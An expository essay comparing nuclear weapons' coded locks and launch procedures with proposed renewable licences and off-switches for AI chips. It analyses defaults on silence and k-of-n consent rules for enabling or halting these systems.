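# Authority to enable and authority to halt in nuclear and AI compute control

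## Permission to start and permission to continue

Some machines are so dangerous that governments do not let the operator alone decide whether to run them. American nuclear weapons have coded locks, and in the past few years researchers have proposed similar locks for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The two kinds of lock have much in common mechanically, but they differ in what happens when nobody acts.

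Two people each do nothing for a week. The first holds the code to a locked warhead, which stays locked, and nobody has reason to notice. The second holds one of the signatures that many AI chips need every week to keep working. When the previous week's signature expires, the chips stop, and so do the data centres that house them and their customers' work, even though the second person gave no order.

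Codes of the first kind have existed since the early 1960s. The weekly signature is a proposal. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, put it forward as one way to get a *soft pause*, a temporary cut of about 90 to 99 percent in the world's available computing power. (Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that runs on digital signatures.)

The person with the warhead code has *authority to enable*, the power to let something start that otherwise stays dormant. The person with the weekly signature has *authority to halt*, the power to end something already running, either by ordering it to stop or by withholding a renewal. A *holder* is any person or body whose code, key, signature or vote the system requires.

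A soft pause would cut compute, the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Developers get compute from specialised chips, wired together by the thousand in data centres. Software is hard to control because anyone can copy a published algorithm or a stolen model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are easier to control because each does one user's work at a time, whoever has it can unplug it, and several thousand in one building draw enough electricity to be hard to hide.

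Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) added in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. By the count of the research group Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Control through chips is incomplete because small models run on ordinary hardware and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. It works best on the largest systems, which are the ones that proposals for a pause target.

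### Four arrangements

Any system of permission has a *default on silence*, which is what it does when no valid message arrives. The default applies whatever the reason for the silence, because a lock cannot detect whether the holder has refused or is asleep, dead or cut off.

| Arrangement | Default on silence | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time unlock | It stays off | The holders, once, to start it | A nuclear weapon with a coded lock |
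| Renewable permission | It runs until the current permission expires, then stops or slows down | The holders, repeatedly, to keep it running | An AI chip that needs new signatures every week |
| Stop order | It keeps running | Whoever wants it to end, and an operator who obeys | A regulator telling a cloud company to shut down a customer's AI system |
| Automatic action on silence | It does something new | The holders, repeatedly, to prevent the action | A missile force with standing orders to fire if its headquarters goes silent |

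The coded lock in the first row is a *permissive action link*, or PAL. It sits in or on a nuclear weapon and prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

*Renewable permission* is permission to operate that expires on a set date, or after a set amount of work, unless the holders renew it. For AI hardware it would be a *chip licence*, a signed digital message that lets a chip do a limited amount of work or run for a limited time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Once the chip has done the permitted work, it shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) compared the idea to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some businesses already use periodically renewed licences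 for hardware.

A *stop order* is a message that ends an operation that would otherwise continue. Governments ordinarily shut things down this way. It requires no special chip, but the operator must be within reach of the law.

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse, partly because people use the name "dead man's switch" for both. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applied it to a chip that stops working when it no longer receives licences. A missile force that fires when it loses contact with its headquarters also responds to a missing message, but it starts an action instead of stopping one. An operator can usually restart an idle chip the next day, but nobody can take back a launch.

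### The same lock on an idle machine and a busy one

Inside the device, the PAL and the licensed chip work the same way. Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits into each chip, and each circuit keeps a count of the operations it may still allow. A valid licence raises the count, each operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuit blocks the part of the chip it guards. The count is zero when the chip powers on, so the chip, like a locked warhead, is intact but does nothing useful until it receives valid permission.

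Sastry and colleagues reasonably cited PALs as a precedent when they discussed how several parties might share the "start switch" for a large AI training run. PALs are a good precedent for the mechanism but a weaker guide to how holders will behave, because behavior depends on the normal state of the world outside the device and on who is worse off while permission is absent.

Nuclear weapons normally sit unused, and no country has fired one in war since 1945. A warhead can be used only once, so it needs permission only once. Until then, a locked warhead gives its owner most of the benefit of an unlocked one, because it deters an enemy who believes the code would arrive in time. A missing code becomes a problem only when the owner wants to fire. The American military worried about that situation and resisted the locks for years, partly out of fear that a malfunction would leave warheads useless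 in a crisis.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated that the largest data center, owned by Amazon and used by the AI company Anthropic, had computing hardware able to draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. If permission lapsed at such a site, the chips would stop running, and the owner would lose money from the first hour, as would the developers and customers who depend on it. Most of them would have had no part in the dispute or accident that delayed the signature.

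Buterin argued that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. That holds as long as the signatures keep coming. If three bodies must each sign once a week, the chips will run as before only if all 156 signatures a year arrive on time. The holders of a warhead code, by contrast, can keep a weapon dormant for decades by doing nothing.

The difference between permission to start and permission to continue also affects how much a holder can gain by refusing. A *holdout* is a holder who refuses agreement to get something in return. The holder of a warhead code has little bargaining power until somebody wants to fire, whereas a holder whose signature keeps data centres running can bargain at every renewal, and can demand more for each day that the chips would stand idle.

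However, some control over AI chips is authority to enable, depending on what the signature covers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a licence to use a chip at all from a licence for one particular action, such as a very large training run. A training run that has not begun is dormant, much like a warhead. If the holders refuse permission, the developer loses that run but can use the chips for other work. The nuclear comparison fits this narrower permission fairly well, and fits worst where all the chips in a building need one signature to keep running.

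### Counting refusals

Most proposals for shared control have more than one holder, which raises the matter of how many must agree. Under a *k-of-n rule*, k of the n holders must agree before permission is valid. Suppose that r of them refuse. Then n − r are left to sign, and permission fails once n − r is smaller than k. The smallest number of refusals that does this is

n − k + 1.

Petrie and colleagues mention several possible rules for chip licences, which could require signatures from one government in a group, a majority, or all of them. In a group of five, stopping the chips would take five refusals if any one government can issue the licence, three if a majority must sign, and one if all must sign.

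Buterin's weekly signature follows a 3-of-3 rule, so n − k + 1, the number of signers who must refuse to halt the chips, is 1. "All three must sign for the chips to run" and "any one of the three may halt them" therefore describe the same rule. The first sounds like a demanding standard of consent and the second like a veto, so people may judge the scheme quite differently depending on which description they hear.

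By the same formula, the number of signatures needed to run the chips and the number of refusals needed to halt them always add up to n + 1. With a fixed set of holders, requiring more signatures therefore lowers the number of refusals needed to halt. With three holders, the even split is two and two. To raise both numbers, the designer has to add holders. With nine, it can take five signatures to run the chips and five refusals to stop them.

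Sastry and colleagues wrote that shared control makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless alone, but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. That power is tolerable for nuclear weapons, which everyone hopes will stay unused, because a veto only leaves them that way. AI chips are normally in use, so a veto interrupts work already under way.

### When the message does not arrive

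The formula assumes that every holder's decision reaches the machine. Drop that assumption, and two arrangements with identical voting power come apart.

Three bodies could supervise a data centre through either a renewable permission or a stop order. A renewable permission requires all three to sign each week for the site to keep running, while a stop order lets any one of them shut it down by sending a message. Either way, each body can end the operation alone. As long as messages get through, the only difference is that a refusal to renew takes effect later than a stop order.

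If the line between the third body and the site breaks, the site keeps running under the stop order because no objection can reach it, but under the renewal it stops when the current permission expires. When all three bodies wanted the work to continue, the renewal therefore produces a *lapse*, the expiry of a permission that nobody decided to end. When the third body had decided that the work must stop, the renewal gives the right result, while under the stop order the site runs on despite an objection it never received.

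Which failure is worse depends on who is likely to cut the communication link. Petrie and colleagues considered the chips' owner the most likely to do so. The owner controls what information reaches the device and could block any stop signal, so they concluded that refusing to renew a chip's permission to run is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. Petrie had in mind chips in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet, where no order would reach them. If the owner of a chip with renewable permission cuts the link, the permission can't be renewed and the chip stops when it expires.

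The argument is convincing for smuggled chips and for owners who mean to cheat. It is less convincing for a large, well-known data centre whose operator would obey a lawful order. Requiring renewal also creates a risk there, because an outsider could stop the chips just by cutting them off from the holders. Even a power failure could cause trouble in Petrie's design, since the count returns to zero when the chips power on again.

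Petrie proposes to handle a severed connection with licences that last for days and backup channels, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise describes a licence that could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip needs no direct internet connection.

Longer licences give engineers more time to repair a failed connection, but they also delay the effect of a refusal to renew. If the holders renew every seven days and each licence lasts fourteen, engineers have seven days to repair a connection that fails on a renewal day before anything stops. But a holder who decides to end the operation must also wait for the last licence to run out, which takes at least seven days and may take nearly fourteen. In general, the time allowed for repairs is also the shortest delay before a refusal takes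 effect. A stop order has no such delay when the operator receives it and obeys. A government could well want both, so that an operator who ignores the order still has to stop when the licence expires.

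## Permissive action links, the codes that unlock a nuclear weapon

The permissive action link grew out of a tour of NATO bases that members of Congress made at the end of 1960. American law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons, even those that allied forces would deliver in a war. But some of these weapons were already aboard allied aircraft on the runway, ready to take off at short notice. Chet Holifield, who made the trip, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody was only a token and that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons. He worried about sabotage, Communists in unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army would seize a weapon.

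Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control that Americans would hold. An ally could then keep a loaded aircraft on alert without being able to detonate the bomb.

American commanders, as well as allies, might fire a nuclear weapon without asking the president. The first nuclear weapons had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*. In 1948 President Truman kept the weapons out of military hands because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. By the later 1950s the armed forces had the weapons, and President Eisenhower had authorized some commanders in advance to use them if an attack left no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven commanders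 had this authority in the years from Eisenhower to Gerald Ford.

General Thomas Power led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), Power had no doubt that he could send the launch order himself if communications with President Kennedy failed.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this difficulty the *always/never dilemma*. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a proper order comes, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Arceneaux (2023) points out in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that steps towards one goal tend to hinder the other. Letting a general fire when the president is out of reach makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes a barrier to a launch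 the president does not want. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than any other weapons.

A coded lock supports civilian control and the "never" requirement, that a weapon never be used without authorization, but it weakens the "always" requirement, that a weapon always work when its use is authorized. It also conflicts with permission given in advance. A commander who is supposed to act after communications fail must already have everything needed to give a valid order, including the code. The lock then still stops a thief or a mutinous ally, but not the commander.

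### Inside the lock

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described the first generation of locks in a paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon could operate. For bombs that were hard to refit, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed in order to arm. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that destroyed their contents if forced open.

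Later designs had longer codes and a harsher response to wrong ones.

| Type of lock | Code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination | Three numbers, later five | Two people could each know half of the five-number version, with the middle number in common |
| Category A | Four digits | The crew entered the code with a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | An aircrew could enter the code from the cockpit; some late models limited the number of tries |
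| Category C | Six digits | It locked out the user after a limited number of tries |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Other codes could switch the weapon to a training mode or disable it |
| Category F | Twelve digits | It disabled the weapon after a series of wrong codes |

The limit on tries matters more than the length of the code. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. If a six-digit lock accepts only ten tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code is one in 100,000, however long the thief has the weapon.

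An attacker might try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code, so designers put it deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing the lock to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) adds that an authorised person can make a weapon disable its own critical parts, and that sensors can trigger the same result if they detect tampering. Even so, the department claimed only that the coded lock would "delay" unauthorised people, not that it would keep them out for good.

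Many of these systems also required two people. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lock that needs two different codes at nearly the same moment, so that no one can arm the weapon alone. This is a 2-of-2 case of the k-of-n rule, so either person can keep the weapon locked.

### The order of June 1962

Wiesner listed four purposes for a lock, in rising order of difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle, or keep a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought existing safeguards already served the first purpose, at least partly, and expected the equipment available in 1962 to add further, probably decisive, protection. He did not review the legal question. He expected the same equipment to deter the forces holding the weapons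 from using them without authority. The fourth purpose was out of reach until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

He also priced five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. The largest, at $23.4 million, covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO's use, whether allied or American units would fire it. That included weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, and completion was estimated for August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest programme on 6 June 1962. His order did not cover the bombers and missiles based in the United States.

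Holifield's committee had asked for locks only where foreign troops might get at the weapons, and saw no need for them on American ships. Officials in the White House and the State and Defense Departments wanted to treat American and allied units alike. The committee rejected this, arguing that locks on weapons wholly in American hands would only cause obstruction or delay.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had a similar objection. He accepted the locks for some places, but he did not want American troops to find their weapons "inoperative" because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters or communications had failed. He said a hastily built lock could in effect disarm its owner. The fear had some basis, since Holifield recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

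Wiesner answered that the code could be sent wherever a launch order could, and that troops who would not fire without an order needed a working line anyway. Any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before the lock existed. This answer works for units that wait for an order. Lemnitzer's objection still applies to a commander who has permission to act after communications fail, unless somebody has given that commander the code beforehand.

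Some of the resistance was personal. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, says that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Both the post and Bellovin's account say the original concern was the host countries. The name was also sensitive, and Bellovin gives an earlier version as "prohibited action link".

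Progress was slow outside the weapons that had prompted the order. Installation in Europe cannot have been finished by September 1962, as some accounts say, because Congress was still holding hearings that month on whether to go that far, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) dates from the following March. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, found that a variety of tactical (battlefield) weapons still had no permissive action links. Equipping them took two more years. In 1981 just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the last of these locks remained in use until 1987. The Navy was the last to finish installing the links, in 1996 or 1997.

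### Eight zeroes

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States. Its lock worked a little differently from the ones in Europe. The code went into a panel in the underground control centre, and without it the crew's launch command would have no effect. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC had set the code to eight zeroes and that everyone knew it. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

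On this account, SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. Blair told Robert McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense when the missiles entered service and believed he had arranged for the locks himself. McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

When a congressional committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeroes to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes more of the reply, in which the Air Force described two separate steps, enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch, with codes that the control centres did not store.

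Blair (2015) responded by citing technical manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 listed the normal setting of the code switches as 00000000. That alone proves little, because the panel that replaced it also had a normal setting, P7P7P7P7P7P7, which was plainly not the launch code. The checklists are better evidence. In the 1973 version, a crew member turned the enable switch, and no step required anyone to enter a code first. The March 1978 version required the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

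Blair's best evidence came from SAC's own history of 1977, since declassified. To prevent an unauthorised launch while one crew member slept, SAC had to end the launch control centre's independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. The code must have been in the control centres before then, so crews had what they needed to unlock their missiles. The procedure that the Air Force described to Congress matches the system after the change, but by Blair's account, the Air Force said that it had applied throughout the 1970s and did not mention the change.

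Blair is therefore right on the main point, but his explanation of SAC's motive is less well supported. The manuals show how the panel worked but not who chose the zeroes or why, and the evidence for that is mainly Blair's own account. McNamara may also have been remembering a different lock. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision about such devices for the missile until a feasibility study was ready. The zeroes also did not allow one officer to start a war, since a launch still normally needed crews in two control centres.

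The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented, and it had a lot to do with money. SAC wanted fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers in a control centre nap during a shift. This broke the rule that two qualified people must watch each other near nuclear controls, though Blair says crews had been breaking it for years. Anyone in the control centre had long been able to open the lock. SAC accepted a lock whose code was kept elsewhere when this made up for the missing observer and let it save on staff.

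### Holding the weapon without the code

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the third-largest nuclear stockpile in the world. Unlike the Minuteman crews, who had both the missile and the code, Ukraine had only physical control of the warheads. Russia controlled the codes and the command system that could fire them.

This is close to the fourth and hardest of Wiesner's cases, in which a foreign power has the weapon and plenty of time to work on it. The most commonly repeated estimate is that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain working control. That figure is a rough guess, since Ukraine never completed the effort, but it fits the American description of the lock as a source of delay. A year's delay is ample protection against a mutinous colonel, who has hours or days before loyal troops arrive, but a government with its own engineers can wait that long.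 Diplomats used the time to negotiate, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to have the weapons destroyed and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

A locked warhead deters only an enemy who expects the code to arrive. An American commander in Germany could expect the president to send the code if Soviet tanks crossed the border. Ukraine could not expect Russia to send it, least of all in a war against Russia. The lock had the same effect on the warhead in both places, but it was a much greater disadvantage to Ukraine because Russia held the code and had different interests.

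After 2001, American officials considered supplying Pakistan with permissive action links to help protect its nuclear arsenal from theft and misuse, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock, even one Pakistan operated itself, might contain a hidden "kill switch" with which the United States could disable their weapons. In November 2007 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had instead provided helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors, training and other help through a secret programme of about $100 million. American officials believed that Pakistan had by then developed coded locks of its own.

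The suspicion was reasonable, because some American locks can disable a weapon on command and a buyer would have trouble proving that a sealed, secret device could not. With a kill switch in place, Pakistan would have held the codes and so the authority to enable a weapon, but the United States could have disabled a working weapon without Pakistan's agreement and perhaps without its knowledge.

France got help in the 1970s in a way that largely avoids this problem. French scientists described their own work on locks to American scientists, who told them when they were going wrong. Lawyers favoured the arrangement because the treaty barred the United States from handing over weapons technology directly, but it also had the advantage of leaving France with a lock that no American had built. The supplier has worries too. When China asked for help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration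 refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about American weapon design.

### What the lock cost its users

Lemnitzer's objections in 1962 all concerned war. He did not say that the locks would hinder training, tie up aircraft or add to his troops' daily work, and there was little reason to expect that they would. In peacetime, a unit guarding a bomb would have worked as usual even if headquarters had withheld the code for a year or lost it for a week. That made the lock tolerable even to officers who disliked it.

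Governments are likely to loosen the lock as war approaches, an option Wiesner offered Kennedy from the start. Arceneaux similarly expects Russia to use coded locks as a barrier in peacetime, and thinks its forces would probably remove that barrier early in a crisis as they prepared the weapons for use.

Unlocking nuclear weapons is much easier than locking them again. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examined what would happen after an American president ordered a small nuclear strike. The unlock codes go out to the crews with the launch order, and the president might also release codes for further strikes in case communications failed later. If the president then changed course, the weapons would stay unlocked until the crews received new codes and equipment by hand. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine might need days or weeks to return to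 port. Whoever holds the codes can therefore enable strikes but cannot quickly use the lock to stop them. Stopping them takes a separate order, which depends on working communications. Blair noted that the Cold War plan for a full nuclear attack included such an order, a coded instruction to cease firing at a set time.

The lock is also a weaker precedent for control shared between countries than its NATO origins suggest. Its purpose was to let the United States alone decide whether to use weapons stationed in allied countries. The allies provided the bases, and often the aircraft and crews, but the United States kept the codes. Except for some dual-key missiles, allies had no lock of their own on American weapons.

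In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. This was a 2-of-2 rule between governments, although only on paper. Knight-Boyle writes that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 voided it, and that later presidents refused to accept anything as binding. A 1958 British-American agreement promised consultation, subject to the "circumstances at the time", and in 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits".

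Two officers who each know half of a combination share control, but they serve under the same president, and either can be replaced for refusing. Governments that jointly held a code would have separate interests and no higher authority to settle a dispute. Six decades of American experience with permissive action links provides very little evidence about how those governments would behave.

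## What nuclear forces do when no message comes

A bomb in storage can wait years for an order, but the crew of a bomber carrying one toward its target must either continue or turn back if no order comes. In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers took off toward their targets, and any crew that reached a set point on its route without an order to continue flew home. The Air Force called this "fail safe" or *positive control*.

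This is the nuclear arrangement closest to a renewable permission, because an operation is already under way and stops if no message comes. It suited bombers because they could turn round, but missiles cannot. Governments also feared that an enemy might deliberately prevent the order by killing the people who would send it. Because of these two problems, nuclear forces adopted other defaults, some of which let silence bring a launch closer.

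### Bombers that turned back

General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, explained the procedure to the other service chiefs in a 1958 note, now public as the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He feared that a Soviet attack would catch the bombers on the ground. Radar gave little warning, and he expected future radars to produce false alarms. Nobody would want to launch missiles on a doubtful warning, because nobody could turn them back. Bombers could take off on the same warning and leave the government time to decide while they were in the air.

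White therefore treated this safe default as a reason to launch sooner. On 1 March 1958 he had instructed the head of SAC to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency, and he told his colleagues that this would not carry "the slightest risk" if the alarm was false.

In tests, the order to continue had reached 95 percent of the aircraft. In a war, the crews that missed it would have flown home with their bombs. White could accept that loss, and he expected better communications to reduce it. The same reliability would be much harder to accept for a message that had to arrive every week, as Buterin's signatures would. The chance of going 52 weeks without a miss would be about 7 percent (0.95^52).

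According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turn-back point varied with every mission, and a crew that received the order to continue still had to check it with its base and get a confirming order. Until then, the flight operated under something like renewable permission, because the crew would turn back if no message came. Once the order was confirmed, the crew would fly on unless SAC sent a recall message, which it could do until the bombs dropped.

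From September to December 1958 SAC also kept armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock from a base in Maine, in a trial called Head Start. According to the National Security Archive, headquarters sent frequent messages that needed no answer, and a different version of the same message would have committed the crews to combat. A crew that kept hearing the routine messages knew its radio worked, so it could be fairly sure that a fault was not the reason it had received no war order.

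### The Soviet complaint

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to take up the flights. Christian Herter, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, acknowledged in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* that fail safe had been public since November 1957. But the president of the United Press news agency had since written an account of an imaginary SAC flight, and Soviet officials made heavy use of it. Eisenhower was distressed that the Department of Defense had apparently approved the releases that led to the protest.

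The UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1958) summarizes the Soviet draft resolution, which called on the United States to stop sending aircraft carrying nuclear bombs toward other countries' frontiers to threaten them, and warned that the practice might lead to atomic war.

The United States denied the charge on the grounds, according to Time, that no SAC aircraft scrambled because of unidentified radar signals had ever reached its turn-back point. At the UN, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. The UN Security Council's *817th Meeting* (1958) records ten votes for the proposal and one against, which was a Soviet veto. The Soviet draft then received only the Soviet vote, with nine against and Sweden abstaining.

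Lodge said the complaint was an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative, said the Americans had put their draft to the vote only to get a Soviet vote against it. His suspicion had some basis, as the State Department's *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* had listed the chance to "dramatize Soviet intransigence" among the advantages of an American resolution.

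Although partly propaganda, the complaint exposed a weakness that White's note had not addressed. Soviet radar could not show whether approaching bombers would turn back. If the Soviet Union had copied the procedure, each air force could have mistaken the other's precaution for an attack. Lodge's inspectors might have counted aircraft, but they could not have known what a crew would do if no message came, and a default to turn back reassures only those who know about it and believe crews will follow it.

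### One crew's objection

A Minuteman missile leaves its silo within a minute of the launch command, and nobody can recall it during its half-hour flight. The Air Force therefore had to put every safeguard before the launch. A committee under the physicist James Fletcher reviewed the new missile, and the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommended a separate system to keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived. It also recommended a barrier between the two officers in a launch control centre so that they could not see each other during a launch.

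A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles and five underground control centres, with two officers on duty in each. A centre normally looks after ten missiles but can command all fifty. After enabling the missiles, the crews send launch votes. Both officers in a centre must turn their switches together to cast one vote. Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that a launch takes two votes from separate crews. The second vote could also come from an aircraft, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

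A launch requires votes from two of the five crews. This k-of-n rule makes launching fairly easy and blocking hard, because four crews (n − k + 1) would have to withhold their votes to prevent a launch.

A crew can also object actively by sending an *inhibit* command. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required that at least two centres normally be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. Any crew that saw signs of an enabling or launch command without having received an authenticated order had to start inhibiting at once.

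The inhibit matters most when only one crew has voted. The system accepts a single vote because an attack might destroy the other centres, but it imposes a delay so that any crews still working can notice the vote and stop it. The 1996 rules set the minimum delay at 30 minutes for some missiles and six hours for others.

| Launch votes | What the other crews do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | One of them inhibits | No launch |
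| One | Nothing | Launch after the delay |
| Two or more | One of them tries to inhibit an authorised launch | The voting crews can override the inhibit |

During the delay, silence from the other crews counts as consent. *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008) listed several reasons they might be silent without consenting. They might be unsure whether an order was valid, or saboteurs might have reached them. One officer might be taking a permitted nap with the alarms disconnected while the officer on watch had also fallen asleep, which Blair wrote was not rare. In such a case, one crew could launch up to all fifty missiles.

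The last row of the table shows how the designers handled the opposite danger, a crew that refuses to let a proper order through. Wiese writes that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. Even if every crew on the ground had become unreliable, the missiles could accept radio commands from an aircraft. A single crew therefore has authority to halt a launch that another crew attempts alone, but not one that the rest support. A crew that wanted something in return for lifting its inhibit would have little to bargain with.

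When only one centre remained in control of a missile in peacetime, the rules required its crew to clear the launch codes from the equipment and keep only the inhibit code, so that the centre could stop a launch but not order one. At higher states of readiness, commanders could allow the launch codes to be reloaded, with two full crews on duty in the same centre.

### The six-hour prompt

In early 2020, Rachel Cohen reported in *Air Force Magazine* that American missile crews must give their missiles what is essentially a stand-down order every six hours. If a crew does not respond to the prompt within ten minutes, she wrote, the system treats the crew as dead and begins to look for a launch command from an aircraft. The article gave some readers the impression that the missiles would fire if their crews fell silent.

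The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explained that a missed answer can cut the ground crews out of the launch process, but the missile still needs a valid launch code from someone else. Robert Hopkins, a historian and retired Air Force pilot, said that any other control centre could answer for one that did not, that a failure to respond led to further inquiries, and that no airborne command posts were flying at the time to take over.

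The 1996 rules forbid crews to let a "hold-off timer" for the airborne launch system reach zero without authority. This is probably the same mechanism. If so, the crews keep exclusive control of the missiles only by renewing it. When that control lapses, the missiles start to accept orders by another route, but they do not shut down or fire.

This default makes sense for a force that has to survive an attack. An airborne route that needed permission from crews who might be dead would be useless, and letting their deaths alone cause a launch would be dangerous. Passing control to someone else avoids both problems, provided that person is alive, in range and under proper orders.

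### Forty-five minutes in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010 a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all fifty of its missiles. According to the Air Force, a control centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The centres regularly check each missile's condition, and these checks had gone out of sync. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to fifty people trying to talk on one walkie-talkie frequency. The evidence pointed to a failed mechanical part.

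The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault. They switched all fifty missiles to one centre, then brought the other centres back into the network, except one that stayed offline for study.

Early press reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed a more worrying report that the intrusion and warhead-removal alarms had also gone offline. The Air Force sent security teams with cameras to inspect all fifty sites, which took several hours. Under 1996 rules, a two-person team had to guard any armed silo whose condition the crews could not monitor, so a fault affecting a whole squadron could require many such teams.

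The missiles stayed in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* pointed out that they could not have launched on their own. They carried only about 3 percent of the country's ready warheads, and the Air Force said an airborne crew could have launched them if the president had given the order. An enemy could have gained from the outage only by knowing about it and attacking almost at once.

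Losing contact therefore led to some hours of inspection and a good deal of embarrassment for the Air Force, but no useful work stopped. The outage also shows that important messages can fail to get through even with a dedicated network and crews on duty day and night. Air Force specialists thought the fault resembled earlier ones at bases in Montana and North Dakota in the late 1990s.

### When the enemy causes the silence

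A broken part caused the silence in Wyoming, but in a war an enemy might cause it deliberately. If nuclear weapons can be used only after a leader sends an order, an attacker can neutralise them by killing the leader or cutting communications, without hitting any missiles. Strategists call this *decapitation*. Blair (2014) described once-secret American studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders.

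A dead holder has the same effect as one who refuses, so n − k + 1 is also the number of holders an enemy must kill or cut off to prevent a launch. If only the president can give the order, that number is one. Requiring a second official's consent leaves it at one but gives the attacker a choice of targets. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) lists this among the arguments for leaving the decision to one person, since an adversary might think it could defeat a shared system by eliminating one of the people whose agreement it needs.

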